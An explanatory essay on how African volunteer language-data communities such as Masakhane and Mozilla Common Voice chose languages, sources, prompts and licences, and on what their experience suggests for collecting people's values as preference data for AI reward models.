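# Volunteer language-data communities as a model for collecting people's values for AI systems

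## What the language-data communities do, and what value data is

A language-data community is a group of people, mostly speakers of the languages they work on, who build datasets and tools for those languages, at first mostly without pay. Several of these groups started in Africa between 2018 and 2020, because the companies and universities that build language technology had collected very little data in most African languages. AI developers also need value data, which is people's judgements about how an AI system should behave. They often get it from a few dozen paid contractors. Can language-data communities show how to ask a wider range of people what an AI system should do?

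### The communities

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school, as an online effort to build machine translation for African languages. *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) lists three aims for the group, which were to build a community of African researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language), to make datasets and tools for them, and to develop remote research methods that other new communities could copy. By February 2020 it had 144 participants from 17 African countries. In place of a first author, the group used the symbol ∀ ("for all") to represent the whole community, and it listed the remaining names in random order.

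Masakhane says on its website that it now has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries. Its African Languages Hub also ran a grant call with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 winning projects, which cover more than 50 languages.

One of the winners is HausaNLP, an open-source community that builds resources for Hausa, which the community describes as the second most spoken language in Africa. Three researchers from universities in Addis Ababa, Hamburg and Trento started EthioNLP at a computational linguistics conference in 2018 to connect people who were working on Ethiopian languages without knowing of one another. Ghana NLP's founders started it because they could find no earlier NLP work on Ghanaian languages.

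Mozilla Common Voice is a public dataset to which people donate recordings of their speech, and anyone may use it to train voice technology (Mozilla Foundation, *Mozilla Common Voice adds 16 new languages and 4600 new hours*). By December 2025, volunteers had given it 38,932 hours of scripted speech in 289 languages (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025).

### Low-resource languages and annotation

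A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) compared the number of Wikipedia articles in different languages with the number of speakers, as of May 2020. Afrikaans had 91,002 articles for 17.5 million speakers. Zulu had 2,219 for 27.8 million, and Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none. They attribute the gap to social causes, such as colonial governments imprisoning authors for writing in their own languages and few people from these societies reaching a PhD. Five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the main NLP conferences of 2018 were African.

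African-language pages still make up only 0.057% of Common Crawl, the open web archive from which most AI builders start, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) by Data Science for Social Impact, a lab at the University of Pretoria. The lab also found that some of the missing text was in the archive but labelled as the wrong language. If software tags a Hausa page as Arabic, people looking for Hausa text won't find it.

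To measure how often this happens, the lab and its partners relied on speakers of 109 languages and dialects, who read 373,230 lines of web text and marked which language each line was in. Attaching labels to data like this is called annotation. An annotator may also mark the names in a sentence, or mark a post as hateful. Using the speakers' labels as the answer key, the lab showed that software built to identify languages beats even the largest general-purpose AI models at this task, by about 24 points out of 100.

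Members do more than annotate. For the same project, 85 contributors in 19 countries listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages for Common Crawl to visit. Its next crawl gained 343,000 African-language pages.

### How much the participants decide

Nekoto and colleagues borrow a scale of participation from environmental health research. The lowest level is crowdsourcing, in which people only supply data. The highest is what the health researchers call "extreme citizen science", in which participants also help define the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results.

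Someone who records scripted sentences for Common Voice is near the bottom of that scale. Masakhane wanted its members to be at the top. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles, and members voted on meeting agendas. A person might arrive wanting school materials in their language, learn to train a translation model from a free online notebook, and end up deciding what text the project needed next. Masakhane tells outside laboratories that its members are "not just annotators or translators", and that it will not support research that treats Africans only as generators of data.

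Nekoto and colleagues present their project as a test of this approach. The group was about a year old and had produced a substantial amount, with over 400 participants and translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of those who answered said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. But the test had no comparison group, because Nekoto and colleagues judged ordinary crowdsourcing infeasible for these languages at the time. Their results therefore show that deep participation can produce data, but not whether it produces better data than paid work would. Not everyone who joins does the work, either. In February 2020, 25 of Masakhane's 144 participants had published a translation result.

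*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that participation is slow because communities need time to trust the researchers, and that it can still take from people without benefiting them.

Most data about values comes from the bottom of the scale. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that the model followed "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", along with those of the contractors they hired. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of six families of AI models, quotes this statement and finds that the developers often leave unclear who chose the objectives that annotators applied.

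### Preference data

Value elicitation means asking people, directly or through choices, how an AI system should behave. AI developers usually do this by recording which of two or more AI answers a person prefers. These records are called preference data.

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money for school fees to a cousin who may never pay it back. A model writes two answers. The first advises the user to protect their savings and decline kindly. The second advises giving a smaller sum as a gift, because relatives should help with schooling. An annotator prefers the second. The resulting record contains the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$, but not the annotator's reasons.

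Developers collect thousands of these records and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard method. It rests on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model: every answer has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In symbols,

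$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write answers that score highly.

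This arithmetic is fine for making a chatbot more agreeable, but it causes trouble for anyone who wants to know what a population values. If 70 of 100 people prefer the gift and 30 prefer the refusal, the best-fitting lead is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The lead would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each had a 70% chance of picking the gift on a given day, so it can't be used to distinguish settled disagreement from shared uncertainty. A chat model trained to get higher scores will also tend to recommend the gift to everybody, including the 30 people who prefer the refusal.

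The best public figures on how many choices it takes are from 2022. Anthropic published a dataset, HH-RLHF, of about 160,000 comparisons. OpenAI had 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Chalkidis counts about 10,000 prompts from the contractors and about 41,000 from OpenAI's customers. The companies gave no totals for the later GPT and Claude models in the survey, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.

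### Principles and safety labels

People can also state their values as principles, which are general rules in words, such as "respect the user's family obligations". In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model checks its own answers against a written list of principles and rewrites the answers to fit. Anthropic took its first list, in 2022, from sources such as the United Nations' declaration of human rights. Ziems and colleagues object that these sources are framed in terms of individual rights, an approach that other ethical traditions may not share.

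A community can read, debate and amend principles more easily than choices. But people have to commit to a principle before they see the cases it will apply to. Someone could sincerely endorse the rule about family obligations and still prefer the kind refusal after reading the two answers about the cousin.

Safety labels are judgements about a single answer. OpenAI's contractors marked whether each answer gave harmful advice, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. A person can mark both answers about the cousin as safe and still prefer one of them, so a safety label can't replace a preference.

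The reverse mistake is also possible. For one part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked workers to provoke its models into harmful answers and then pick the *more* harmful of the two. The records have the same form as preference data, but anyone who assumed the workers wanted the answers they picked would get their values backwards.

### Five decisions

Someone who sets out to collect either kind of data, for a language or for values, has to settle the same five things.

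1. Who is asked. Masakhane found people through the Indaba, meetups, universities and Twitter, and took whoever came, which brings in self-selection (the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't). OpenAI hired its 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States.

2. About what. In Masakhane's translation project, participants picked the languages they cared about. OpenAI took most of its prompts from what customers had typed into its service, so people who weren't customers had little say in which questions came up. Anthropic let its workers raise any topic they liked.

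3. On what terms. Masakhane wants research to be open and also wants Africans to keep ultimate ownership of the data that represents them, and these two wishes can pull against each other. Common Voice's December 2025 release had two datasets for Dholuo, a Kenyan language, one under a public-domain dedication and the other under a licence called Nwulite Obodo. In value data the company usually sets the terms. Anthropic published its comparisons, and OpenAI published none for the GPT series.

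4. How answers are checked. Common Voice relies on volunteers to review one another's recordings, and they fall behind: in the June 2026 edition of Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*, the organisers asked for help with the roughly 25% of scripted recordings that nobody had yet validated. Many text projects have several annotators label the same item and compute an agreement score. OpenAI screened its contractors before it hired them, partly on how far their rankings and their flags for sensitive content matched those of its researchers. Anthropic did no filtering of that sort.

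5. How answers are merged. When annotators disagree about a label, a project can take the majority's answer, ask a senior reviewer, or keep every individual label as first given. Reward models merge too, as the 70 and the 30 above show, and developers thin the data before that. OpenAI dropped ties. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

### Where the comparison may break

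If three annotators mark Kano as a place in the sentence "Amina flew from Kano to Nairobi" and a fourth marks it as a person, the fourth has made a mistake. A second look would settle it, and a reviewer who overrules the odd label improves the dataset. But if three annotators prefer the gift to the cousin and a fourth prefers the refusal, the fourth may have understood both answers perfectly well. More care won't make the four agree, and a reviewer who overrules the fourth removes a person's view by treating it as an error.

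The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between preferences and the labels on a set of mathematics problems. People state their preferences under instructions, in a culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Screening contractors by how well they match the researchers, as OpenAI did, is a sensible way to test whether they can spot a violent passage. But using that screening to choose whose rankings to collect favours people who already share the researchers' taste.

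Both language data and value data can contain factual errors and matters of judgement, though. The same textbook warns that annotators may reward a confident but wrong answer, which is an error in a preference dataset that checking could fix. When Nekoto and colleagues had volunteers correct machine translations into Igbo, the volunteers had to choose among dialects and discuss whether a word like "data" should have an Igbo equivalent or stay as a loan, with no answer key for either question. A label for hateful speech is harder still to classify, because it depends both on what the words mean in that language and on what the annotator finds hateful. So the useful question about any label is whether a better-informed annotator would have changed it.

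Another difficulty is who has the right to decide. Igbo speakers have an obvious claim to decide how Igbo data should look, and their choices don't limit Yoruba speakers, who can build their own dataset. But a widely used AI system affects people who share no language or community, including some who never use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to write up clinical notes. If all these people's values go into one reward model, one group's answer about the cousin displaces another's.

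## How communities chose languages, sources and topics

In Masakhane's 2020 translation study, Nekoto and colleagues let the 33 participants who built the translation models choose the languages, and each participant worked on the ones they valued most. Together they produced 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with its score on a fixed test. Most of the models translate from English into one of 39 African languages. The rest translate from French or into English.

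Selecting languages by number of speakers would have given a different list. A published scale sorts languages into six groups by how much data exists for them. Of the chosen languages, 16 were in the lowest group and 11 were in the second lowest. Dendi, one of the 16, has about 257,000 speakers.

People with no technical training could take part because more experienced researchers from abroad taught them to train models. The researchers learned about the languages and their speakers in return. The group met every week by video and posted its notes so that people who missed a meeting could catch up. Participants submitted their finished models to a public repository themselves, which gave them a sense of ownership and let others contact them.

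Communities didn't have to vote on which languages to include, because adding a model for one language took nothing away from the others. A list of prompts for collecting data on people's values can grow in the same way.

### Their own texts, and a missionary corpus

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences in two languages, and few such pairs existed. Some members set out to make more:

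- A Nigerian team translated its own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses. The team wanted models to learn from text that represented its culture.
- A Namibian participant held sessions with speakers of Damara to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.
- A translator at South Africa's parliament worked with a programmer to extract the parliament's records in the country's languages. The records were public, but they sat behind internal tools that made them hard to reach.

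Each of these collections reflects the person who started it. A model trained only on the Damara sessions would handle a description of a wedding dress better than a conversation at a clinic.

But most of the 46 models were trained on JW300, a collection of translated texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. It covered 343 languages, according to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), and consisted mostly of articles from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!* A typical low-resource language had between 50,000 and 100,000 sentences, and for many of these languages no other source was nearly as large. JW300 later went offline after a copyright complaint.

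Jehovah's Witnesses produced the texts in JW300 for missionary work. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) warns that religious text may not match the norms of communities where most people follow another religion. It also describes a model trained on JW300 that often filled gaps in sentences with biblical names.

JW300 did cover a range of subjects, though. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of Guinea-Bissau Creole, used texts from the same publisher and found discussions of money, transport, relationships and technology, in more informal language than the Bible's. Someone who checked JW300 against a list of topics might well have approved it, because the list wouldn't show that one organisation had chosen what to say about money and relationships. The same check would also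 fail to detect that a set of value prompts covered every area of life from only one point of view.

### What the volunteers' corrections showed

Like its training data, the study's main test came from a single publisher. Nekoto and colleagues built the test from the English sentences translated into the largest number of languages in JW300, so a model could do well by learning that publisher's common phrases.

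To test how well the models translated text from other sources, 11 members corrected machine translations in nine languages, often asking family or friends which wording was best. They had no instructions about how many sentences to correct or how long to spend. Within ten days they had returned 707 corrected translations according to the study's total, though its figures for the individual languages add up to 747. Some sentences came from TED talks. Others were the 39 questions and statements of a real survey about COVID-19, so the corrected versions could go straight to respondents.

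The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a reference translation. The scale runs from 0 to 100.

| Language | Size of training data | Religious test | COVID survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 9.76 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | – | 7.90 |
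| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 and 26.56 | 20.42 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | – | 60.47 |

The Dendi model looked usable on the religious test, but correctors had to change almost everything in its version of the survey. Igbo and Yoruba had nearly the same amount of training data and similar scores on the religious test, but on the survey Igbo's score fell to 11.94 and Yoruba's rose to 85.92.

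These changes need careful reading because the scores use different reference texts. The reference for the religious test is the publisher's existing translation. For the survey and the talks, it is the volunteer's own correction of the machine translation. People who correct a text tend to keep its wording where they can, so this method usually gives higher scores than a comparison with an independent translation. The rise for Yoruba therefore doesn't show that the model was better at epidemics than at religion. The fall for Igbo is stronger evidence of a real difference, since the score dropped even with a method that usually raises it.

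Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to dialect. Igbo has many dialects, and both the training data and the model's output mixed them, but the evaluator had to choose one. If the model used a word from another dialect, the evaluator might replace it, and the score would fall even though other Igbo speakers might have accepted it.

Dialect probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Igbo model scored 33.74 on the TED talks, where mixed dialects should have caused the same trouble. For the survey, the Yoruba corrections came to about 9 edits per 100 words and the Igbo ones to about 85. That gap could reflect a good Yoruba model or a lenient Yoruba evaluator, and with only one set of corrections per language, the two can't be separated.

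For Hausa, two volunteers corrected the same 39 items, which made it possible to check how far they agreed. The overall scores from their corrections were almost identical, but the volunteers agreed only partly about where the model had failed. The correlation between their scores for individual sentences was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both volunteers' corrections ranked the sentences in the same order from best to worst.

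This matters whenever one person's judgement stands for a group. The figure "Igbo: 11.94" partly reflects one speaker's dialect, but a reader will take it as a fact about a model and a language. If a developer asks a single Igbo speaker whether an answer about family money is acceptable "in Igbo culture", the result will have the same flaw. It will also be harder to spot, because an evaluator can say which dialect they used, but few people could say which of their views on family money come from their region, their church or their parents. Having a second person judge the same items would reveal disagreement, but finding out how common each view is takes many more people.

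### Choosing newspapers

News is the usual alternative to religious text. *MasakhaPOS* (2023), a dataset that marks the parts of speech in 20 African languages, used news partly because it is the most available kind of text after religious material. For *MasakhaNER*, volunteers marked dates and the names of people, places and organisations in ten languages. Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) chose widely spoken languages for which they could find both online news and annotators.

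They wanted local sources so that the data would be relevant to native speakers, and they found annotators from the same regions as the sources. The Luganda text came from the newspaper Bukedde and the Luo text from the radio station Ramogi FM. But for Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Amharic and Nigerian Pidgin, they used the African-language services of foreign broadcasters: the BBC, Voice of America and Deutsche Welle. Luo had 921 sentences, while each of the other languages had at least 2,500.

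Choosing a news outlet as a source also means choosing its dialect and spelling. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, notes that the big international broadcasters all use the Hausa of Kano, which people regard as the standard form. A dataset built from their articles will contain little of any other Hausa dialect, whatever the annotators speak. In Yoruba, the BBC and Voice of Nigeria often leave out the marks that show tone and distinguish certain vowels. Without them, the words for money, broom, business, honour, hand and group are all spelled "owo".

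Speakers can repair some of this. For *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), which extended the dataset to more languages, native speakers restored the missing Yoruba marks by hand before anyone annotated the text. The project also considered using Wikipedia but rejected it because of its poor quality.

Other projects gave up on existing text in local languages. *Neural Machine Translation for Extremely Low-Resource African Languages* (2020) describes a search for writing in Bambara, a language of Mali, that found mostly text of little or no use, partly because writers often hadn't followed the standard spelling. In *Low-Resourced Machine Translation for Senegalese Wolof Language* (2023), Mbaye and colleagues had the same spelling problem with social media posts in Wolof, so they collected French texts and had linguists translate them. In *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021), researchers instead worked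 with university language departments and the Ewe Academy in Togo to make competing spellings uniform.

Consistent spelling makes it easier to train a translation model. But schools in Senegal don't teach Wolof, as Mbaye and colleagues point out, and few people follow the official spelling rules, so a project that accepts only standard spelling excludes most people who write the language. That would be a mistake when collecting values, because people's spelling doesn't affect what they think about, for example, lending money to relatives, and a project can correct it afterwards.

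Translating from English or French also affects which topics the data covers. For the Masakhane news corpus in *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), native speakers translated articles from local English- and French-language newspapers. The translators knew the languages and societies well, but editors writing for readers of English and French had already chosen which stories to cover. *MasakhaPOS* then used this corpus for 12 of its languages.

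Borrowed categories can have a similar effect. *MasakhaNEWS* (2023), a dataset for sorting articles by topic, uses categories modelled on those of the BBC's English site: business, entertainment, health, politics, sports and technology. An article about a dispute over farmland or a church would have to go into one of those categories or be left out.

### How Common Voice communities choose sentences and dialects

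In Common Voice, volunteers make most of these decisions language by language. Speakers ask Mozilla to add their language, then translate the website. *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (2025) describes how Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues did this for three Kenyan languages, Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo. They had to translate over a thousand pieces of text for each language and invent words for things like "database" and "download".

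The volunteers then need sentences for people to read aloud. *Common Voice* (2019) describes that year's rules. A language with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles took its sentences from Wikipedia, using extraction rules that its community had written. Afrikaans and nearly every other African language had far fewer articles than that number, so their speakers had to find or write sentences themselves, and two out of three reviewers had to approve each one. Recording could start once there were 5,000 sentences.

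Reviewers can greatly affect the content. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that community reviewers approved only about 5,000 of some 27,000 extracted sentences. A single contributor can also affect it. One man who ran a Pashto dictionary project added thousands of sentences, which brought in vocabulary from his own work. Common Voice has sorted its sentences into 11 topics since version 17 of the dataset, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), and this makes it easier to see what a language's speakers have been reading aloud.

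The Kenyan team collected 30,000 sentences per language. Contributors could write their own sentences or copy them from public-domain material. Some wanted to use the Bible, but most Bibles in Kenya's local languages are under copyright. Mbogho and colleagues suggested using it for inspiration instead, since a Bible story might remind a contributor of something else to write about. They argue that foreign texts can prompt local ideas in this way.

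The team also recorded conversations. When speakers used a word from another language, the transcribers replaced it, because mixed speech was outside the project's scope. Mbogho and colleagues worry that Swahili words are rapidly replacing Kidaw'ida ones, so the rule suits a project meant to preserve the language, but it makes the transcripts differ from what people said. If a project collecting people's values edited their answers this way, it would record how its editors think people should talk.

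Choosing which dialects to include is harder than choosing sentences. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) found that Common Voice had no central policy on which varieties to include, although Mozilla was preparing one. Stating an accent was optional, and most contributors to the English dataset didn't do it. The list of native accents didn't include African American English.

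Speakers who draw up their own list of dialects also have to leave some out. *Awal* (2025) describes a community platform for Tamazight, the language of the Amazigh people of North Africa. The platform offers contributors five labels: Standard Moroccan Tamazight, Central, Tarifit, Tachelhit and Other. The list is a compromise between community members who disagreed about how far to standardise the dialects, and it omits some varieties, especially those from outside Morocco. The Awal team acknowledges this, so later users know whose speech is likely to be missing. A project that collects people's values needs a similar note about its labels for religion, region or ethnic group.

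### Whoever writes the prompts

Recent speech projects often ask people open questions instead of giving them sentences to read, which is close to asking about their values. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech-recognition project covering more than 1,600 languages, the organisers wrote a central pool of over 1,500 prompts. They only wanted to record people talking, but at least one prompt is about values. It asks whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and why.

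They accepted that no single set of questions would feel equally relevant everywhere, so they let participants skip any they disliked. But skipping doesn't let participants add a missing question. If the people writing the questions don't think to ask about paying a cousin's school fees, the subject will come up only by chance.

For *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a dataset for five Kenyan languages, language leads and other local experts wrote 4,727 text prompts in English or Swahili, which the team then translated into all five languages. Each language also had its own team to find culturally relevant pictures for people to describe.

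*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) covers seven South African languages. For each one, a lead and a few assistants wrote at least 2,000 prompts directly in their own language, without translating any. They worked from an English menu whose main subjects came from the project. They chose a broad subject such as health, then a topic and a subtopic, and could adjust the topics to suit local life. Their training taught them to ask for reasons, as in "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" Colleagues reviewed the prompts, and the lead approved them.

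The wording of a question strongly affects which values the data can record. If the prompt about the cousin who needs money for school fees reads "How do I tell my cousin no?", both of the model's answers will be refusals, and annotators will choose the kinder one. The records will show that people value kindness but will contain nothing about whether relatives have a duty to help, even if every annotator believes that they do.

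The formula for training reward models gives the same result. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of two parts, $d$ for how well it honours family duty and $p$ for how polite it is. If both answers refuse equally firmly, $d$ is the same for each and cancels out of the difference that decides the choice:

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = p(x,y^+) - p(x,y^-)$$

The choice then shows nothing about $d$, and hiring more annotators from more countries doesn't help. Somebody has to write a prompt that leaves the question of duty open, such as "My cousin has asked me for school fees. What should I do?", and somebody has to make sure the two answers differ on it. So whoever writes the prompts, and whoever or whatever produces the answers, determines which values can show up in the data.

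### Interest and need

Contributors who choose their own material may pick what interests them rather than what most speakers face. Mbogho and colleagues chose their three languages because they were the researchers' home languages. They add that a language as small as Kidaw'ida, with about half a million speakers, is less likely to have a trained researcher who could start such work. Choosing this way leaves out languages that have no enthusiast and problems that no enthusiast has. For example, people who volunteer to translate songs and prayers may never translate conversations about clinic appointments.

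Some projects have instead chosen topics according to need. *Kallaama* (2024) contains transcribed recordings in three languages of Senegal, in which farmers, agricultural advisers and managers of food businesses talk about agriculture. In *AfriVoices-KE*, 2,624 of the 4,727 text prompts are about farming and food. In the isiZulu part of *Swivuriso*, farming and health make up about a third of the hours, and culture and society about 8%. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for ten African languages, covers health and cultural news because errors there do harm and misinformation is common.

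These subjects matter to many people, but it was the organisers who judged what people needed, and practical limits also influenced their choices. The *AfrIFact* team also considered where it could find source text, and it chose languages partly by number of speakers and by what was available on the web. Dendi would rank low on both criteria. It has a benchmark because the 33 volunteers of 2020 followed their own interests.

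The objection is therefore weaker for languages than for topics. Volunteers reached languages that a sensible central plan would have passed over, but nothing suggests that the texts they chose matched the problems of ordinary speakers. A value project could divide the work as *Swivuriso* did. Organisers would reserve a share of the prompts for situations that evidence such as household surveys shows to be common, and speakers would write the questions in their own languages. For the remaining prompts, the writers could choose any subject.

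The organisers could also easily check the result by showing the finished prompts to speakers who hadn't written any and asking which of the situations they had faced in the past year. If most people had faced very few of them, the prompts would mainly reflect the writers' own interests.

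## How contributors consented and kept rights

In October and November 2025, 59 Dholuo speakers in Kenya read sentences into their phones for a speech dataset called DhoNam, and all of them consented. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), the dataset's page on Mozilla's data-sharing site, the organisers told contributors how the collection worked, what the recordings were for and which licence would apply, and contributors had to confirm that they understood. The organisers asked only these 59 people for consent, but a company that trains a model on the recordings can sell it to all of the 4.2 to 5 million people who speak Dholuo.

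Someone can license data only if they have a right to refuse its use. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) traces such rights to copyright, data-protection law, contracts, trade secrets and technical locks. These protect particular texts, recordings, datasets or people, but they do not let Dholuo speakers as a group decide how Dholuo is used. Projects therefore have to make their own arrangements for community consent, which is a group's agreement to the use of something it holds in common.

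The people concerned may also want different things. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, studied Masakhane, Ghana NLP and KenCorpus, which collects text and speech in Kenyan languages. Researchers in these groups want data that they can copy, change and share freely. Institutions with large archives want to remain able to sell their material. When researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for material in local languages, they learned that the material might have commercial value and that they would need a licence. People who contribute their voices or traditions don't want to be shut out of the tools that others build from them.

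Okorie and Marivate's main example is MakerereNLP, a Masakhane project that included voice recordings donated by people in East Africa. Its licence lets a company turn the recordings into a product and charge those same people for it, though Okorie and Marivate report no such sale. They are not neutral, because Okorie co-wrote an alternative licence and Marivate co-founded the Masakhane Research Foundation.

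### The dispute over JW300

Masakhane had no permission to use JW300, the collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts on which it trained most of its early models. Agić and Vulić, who compiled the collection, listed its licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish" on their conference poster for *JW300*. CC-BY-NC-SA is a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms. But only the publisher, as the copyright holder, could grant such a licence, and it had not done so.

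As interest in its models grew, Masakhane asked for advice from CIPIT, a centre for intellectual property law in Nairobi. CIPIT found that a notice on the website expressly ruled out text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. CIPIT asked the publisher for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the publisher declined. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, called the answer "a blatant no". This account comes from Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries, which co-organised a conference in January 2023 that discussed the case.

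Whether Masakhane's members had broken the law depended on where they were. A researcher in the United States might reasonably have relied on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Kenya has a narrower exception and Ghana has none. In the European Union, research organisations may mine text for scientific research even if a contract forbids it, according to *Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing*, a case study of the dispute. A group with members in many countries couldn't rely on the most generous of these laws.

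Masakhane stopped using the dataset. OPUS, a public library of translated texts, removed it after the legal audit, as van Gassen records in *Open but Incompatible* (2026). The models Masakhane had already trained still exist.

In this dispute, the publisher had the kind of control that many language communities want over their own data. Speakers of the 300 or so languages had no part in its decision. The power to refuse a use of the data can help or hurt speakers, depending on who has it.

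### What the usual licences allow

Most African language datasets carry a standard Creative Commons licence. The table compares four of these licences with NOODL, which Okorie and Omino wrote.

| Licence | Must users give credit? | Must adaptations carry the same terms? | Is commercial use allowed? | Must users give something back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | No | No | Yes | No |
| CC BY | Yes | No | Yes | No |
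| CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CC BY-NC | Yes | No | No | No |
| NOODL | Yes | Yes | Accounts differ | Yes, in high-income countries |

The Creative Commons licences give a student in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, a report that Mozilla commissioned from the think tank Open Future, explains why this can harm the student. Both can download the same dataset, but the company already has computers, engineers and other data to combine with it, so it can release a product first and take the market that local developers hoped to serve.

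Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a composite story, based on conversations with African developers, linguists and data scientists between 2019 and 2024. Four African researchers build a collection of labelled text in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A large technology company uses it to make a translation tool that local schools and the original contributors can't afford. The story is good evidence of what the people in those conversations fear, but it only weakly indicates how often this happens.

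The funder's role in the story is realistic. Creative Commons wrote in February 2026 that funders often require CC BY or CC0 for publicly funded research. It also acknowledged that its licences can't prevent extractive reuse once a resource is open. Some researchers can choose their licence, but Okorie, who ran a workshop exercise on picking one, concluded that many people in the field were using open licences without fully understanding them. The volunteers who record sentences for those researchers probably understand the licences even less.

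### NOODL step by step

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) sets out different terms for different users in one document. Its makers launched it in September 2024 at a workshop during the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* goes through the clauses.

Suppose a researcher in Accra and a company in California both want to use DhoNam.

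1. Both must credit the people who made the dataset and keep its copyright notices.
2. Both must share alike. If either of them publishes an adapted version, for example one with corrected sentences, it has to carry NOODL or a licence with similar terms.
3. The researcher pays nothing. People in countries that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income get a free, irrevocable right to use the data, change it and share it within developing countries. Before sending it anywhere else, they have to check where the recipient is.
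4. The company must give a benefit before it uses the data. The dataset's provider decides what the benefit is. It could be money, access to computers, training, or a joint project in which the contributors help to build the product.

Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence, but gets it back by fixing the breach within 30 days.

Share-alike alone would put little pressure on the company, because the condition applies only when somebody passes on an adapted dataset. A company can train a model, keep its copy of the data private and sell access to the model. Tarkowski compares this with free software, where developers wrote a stricter licence because companies could run modified programs as online services without distributing them. NOODL avoids this gap, at least on paper, because its terms call for the benefit before any use.

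The licence's terms on commercial use are less clear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell what they make only outside those countries, so not to their own communities. CIPIT agrees. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text and thinks nearly all of the licence's effect comes from the fourth step. A start-up in Kisumu that wants to sell Dholuo dictation software to local clinics needs to know which account is right. If Okorie and Omino are right, Dholuo speakers won't have to pay a local firm for tools made from their own speech, but the local firms that could build those tools won't be allowed to sell them there.

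### The Dholuo workshops and the split sheet

Mozilla chose the Dholuo community to pilot a community-centred licence on Common Voice. Maseno University reports that Dholuo speakers, linguists, lawyers and AI researchers met at a workshop there to discuss and co-create one. According to Tarkowski, the people making the dataset then decided to adopt NOODL. The dataset's own page has the weaker wording that community representatives "helped determine" the choice. The organisers also taught them how the licences differ.

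However, Omino, who facilitated the workshop, had co-written NOODL, one of the alternatives she was explaining to participants. She knew the subject better than almost anyone, but she was not independent. A value-data project would have the same problem if the company that wanted people's answers also explained the consent terms. The project could pay an independent adviser to explain them instead.

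The 59 speakers weren't a cross-section of the community either. Twenty-eight were under 30, and none was 60 or older. Much of African culture is oral, according to the dataset's page, and in an oral culture older people might well claim the most say over the language.

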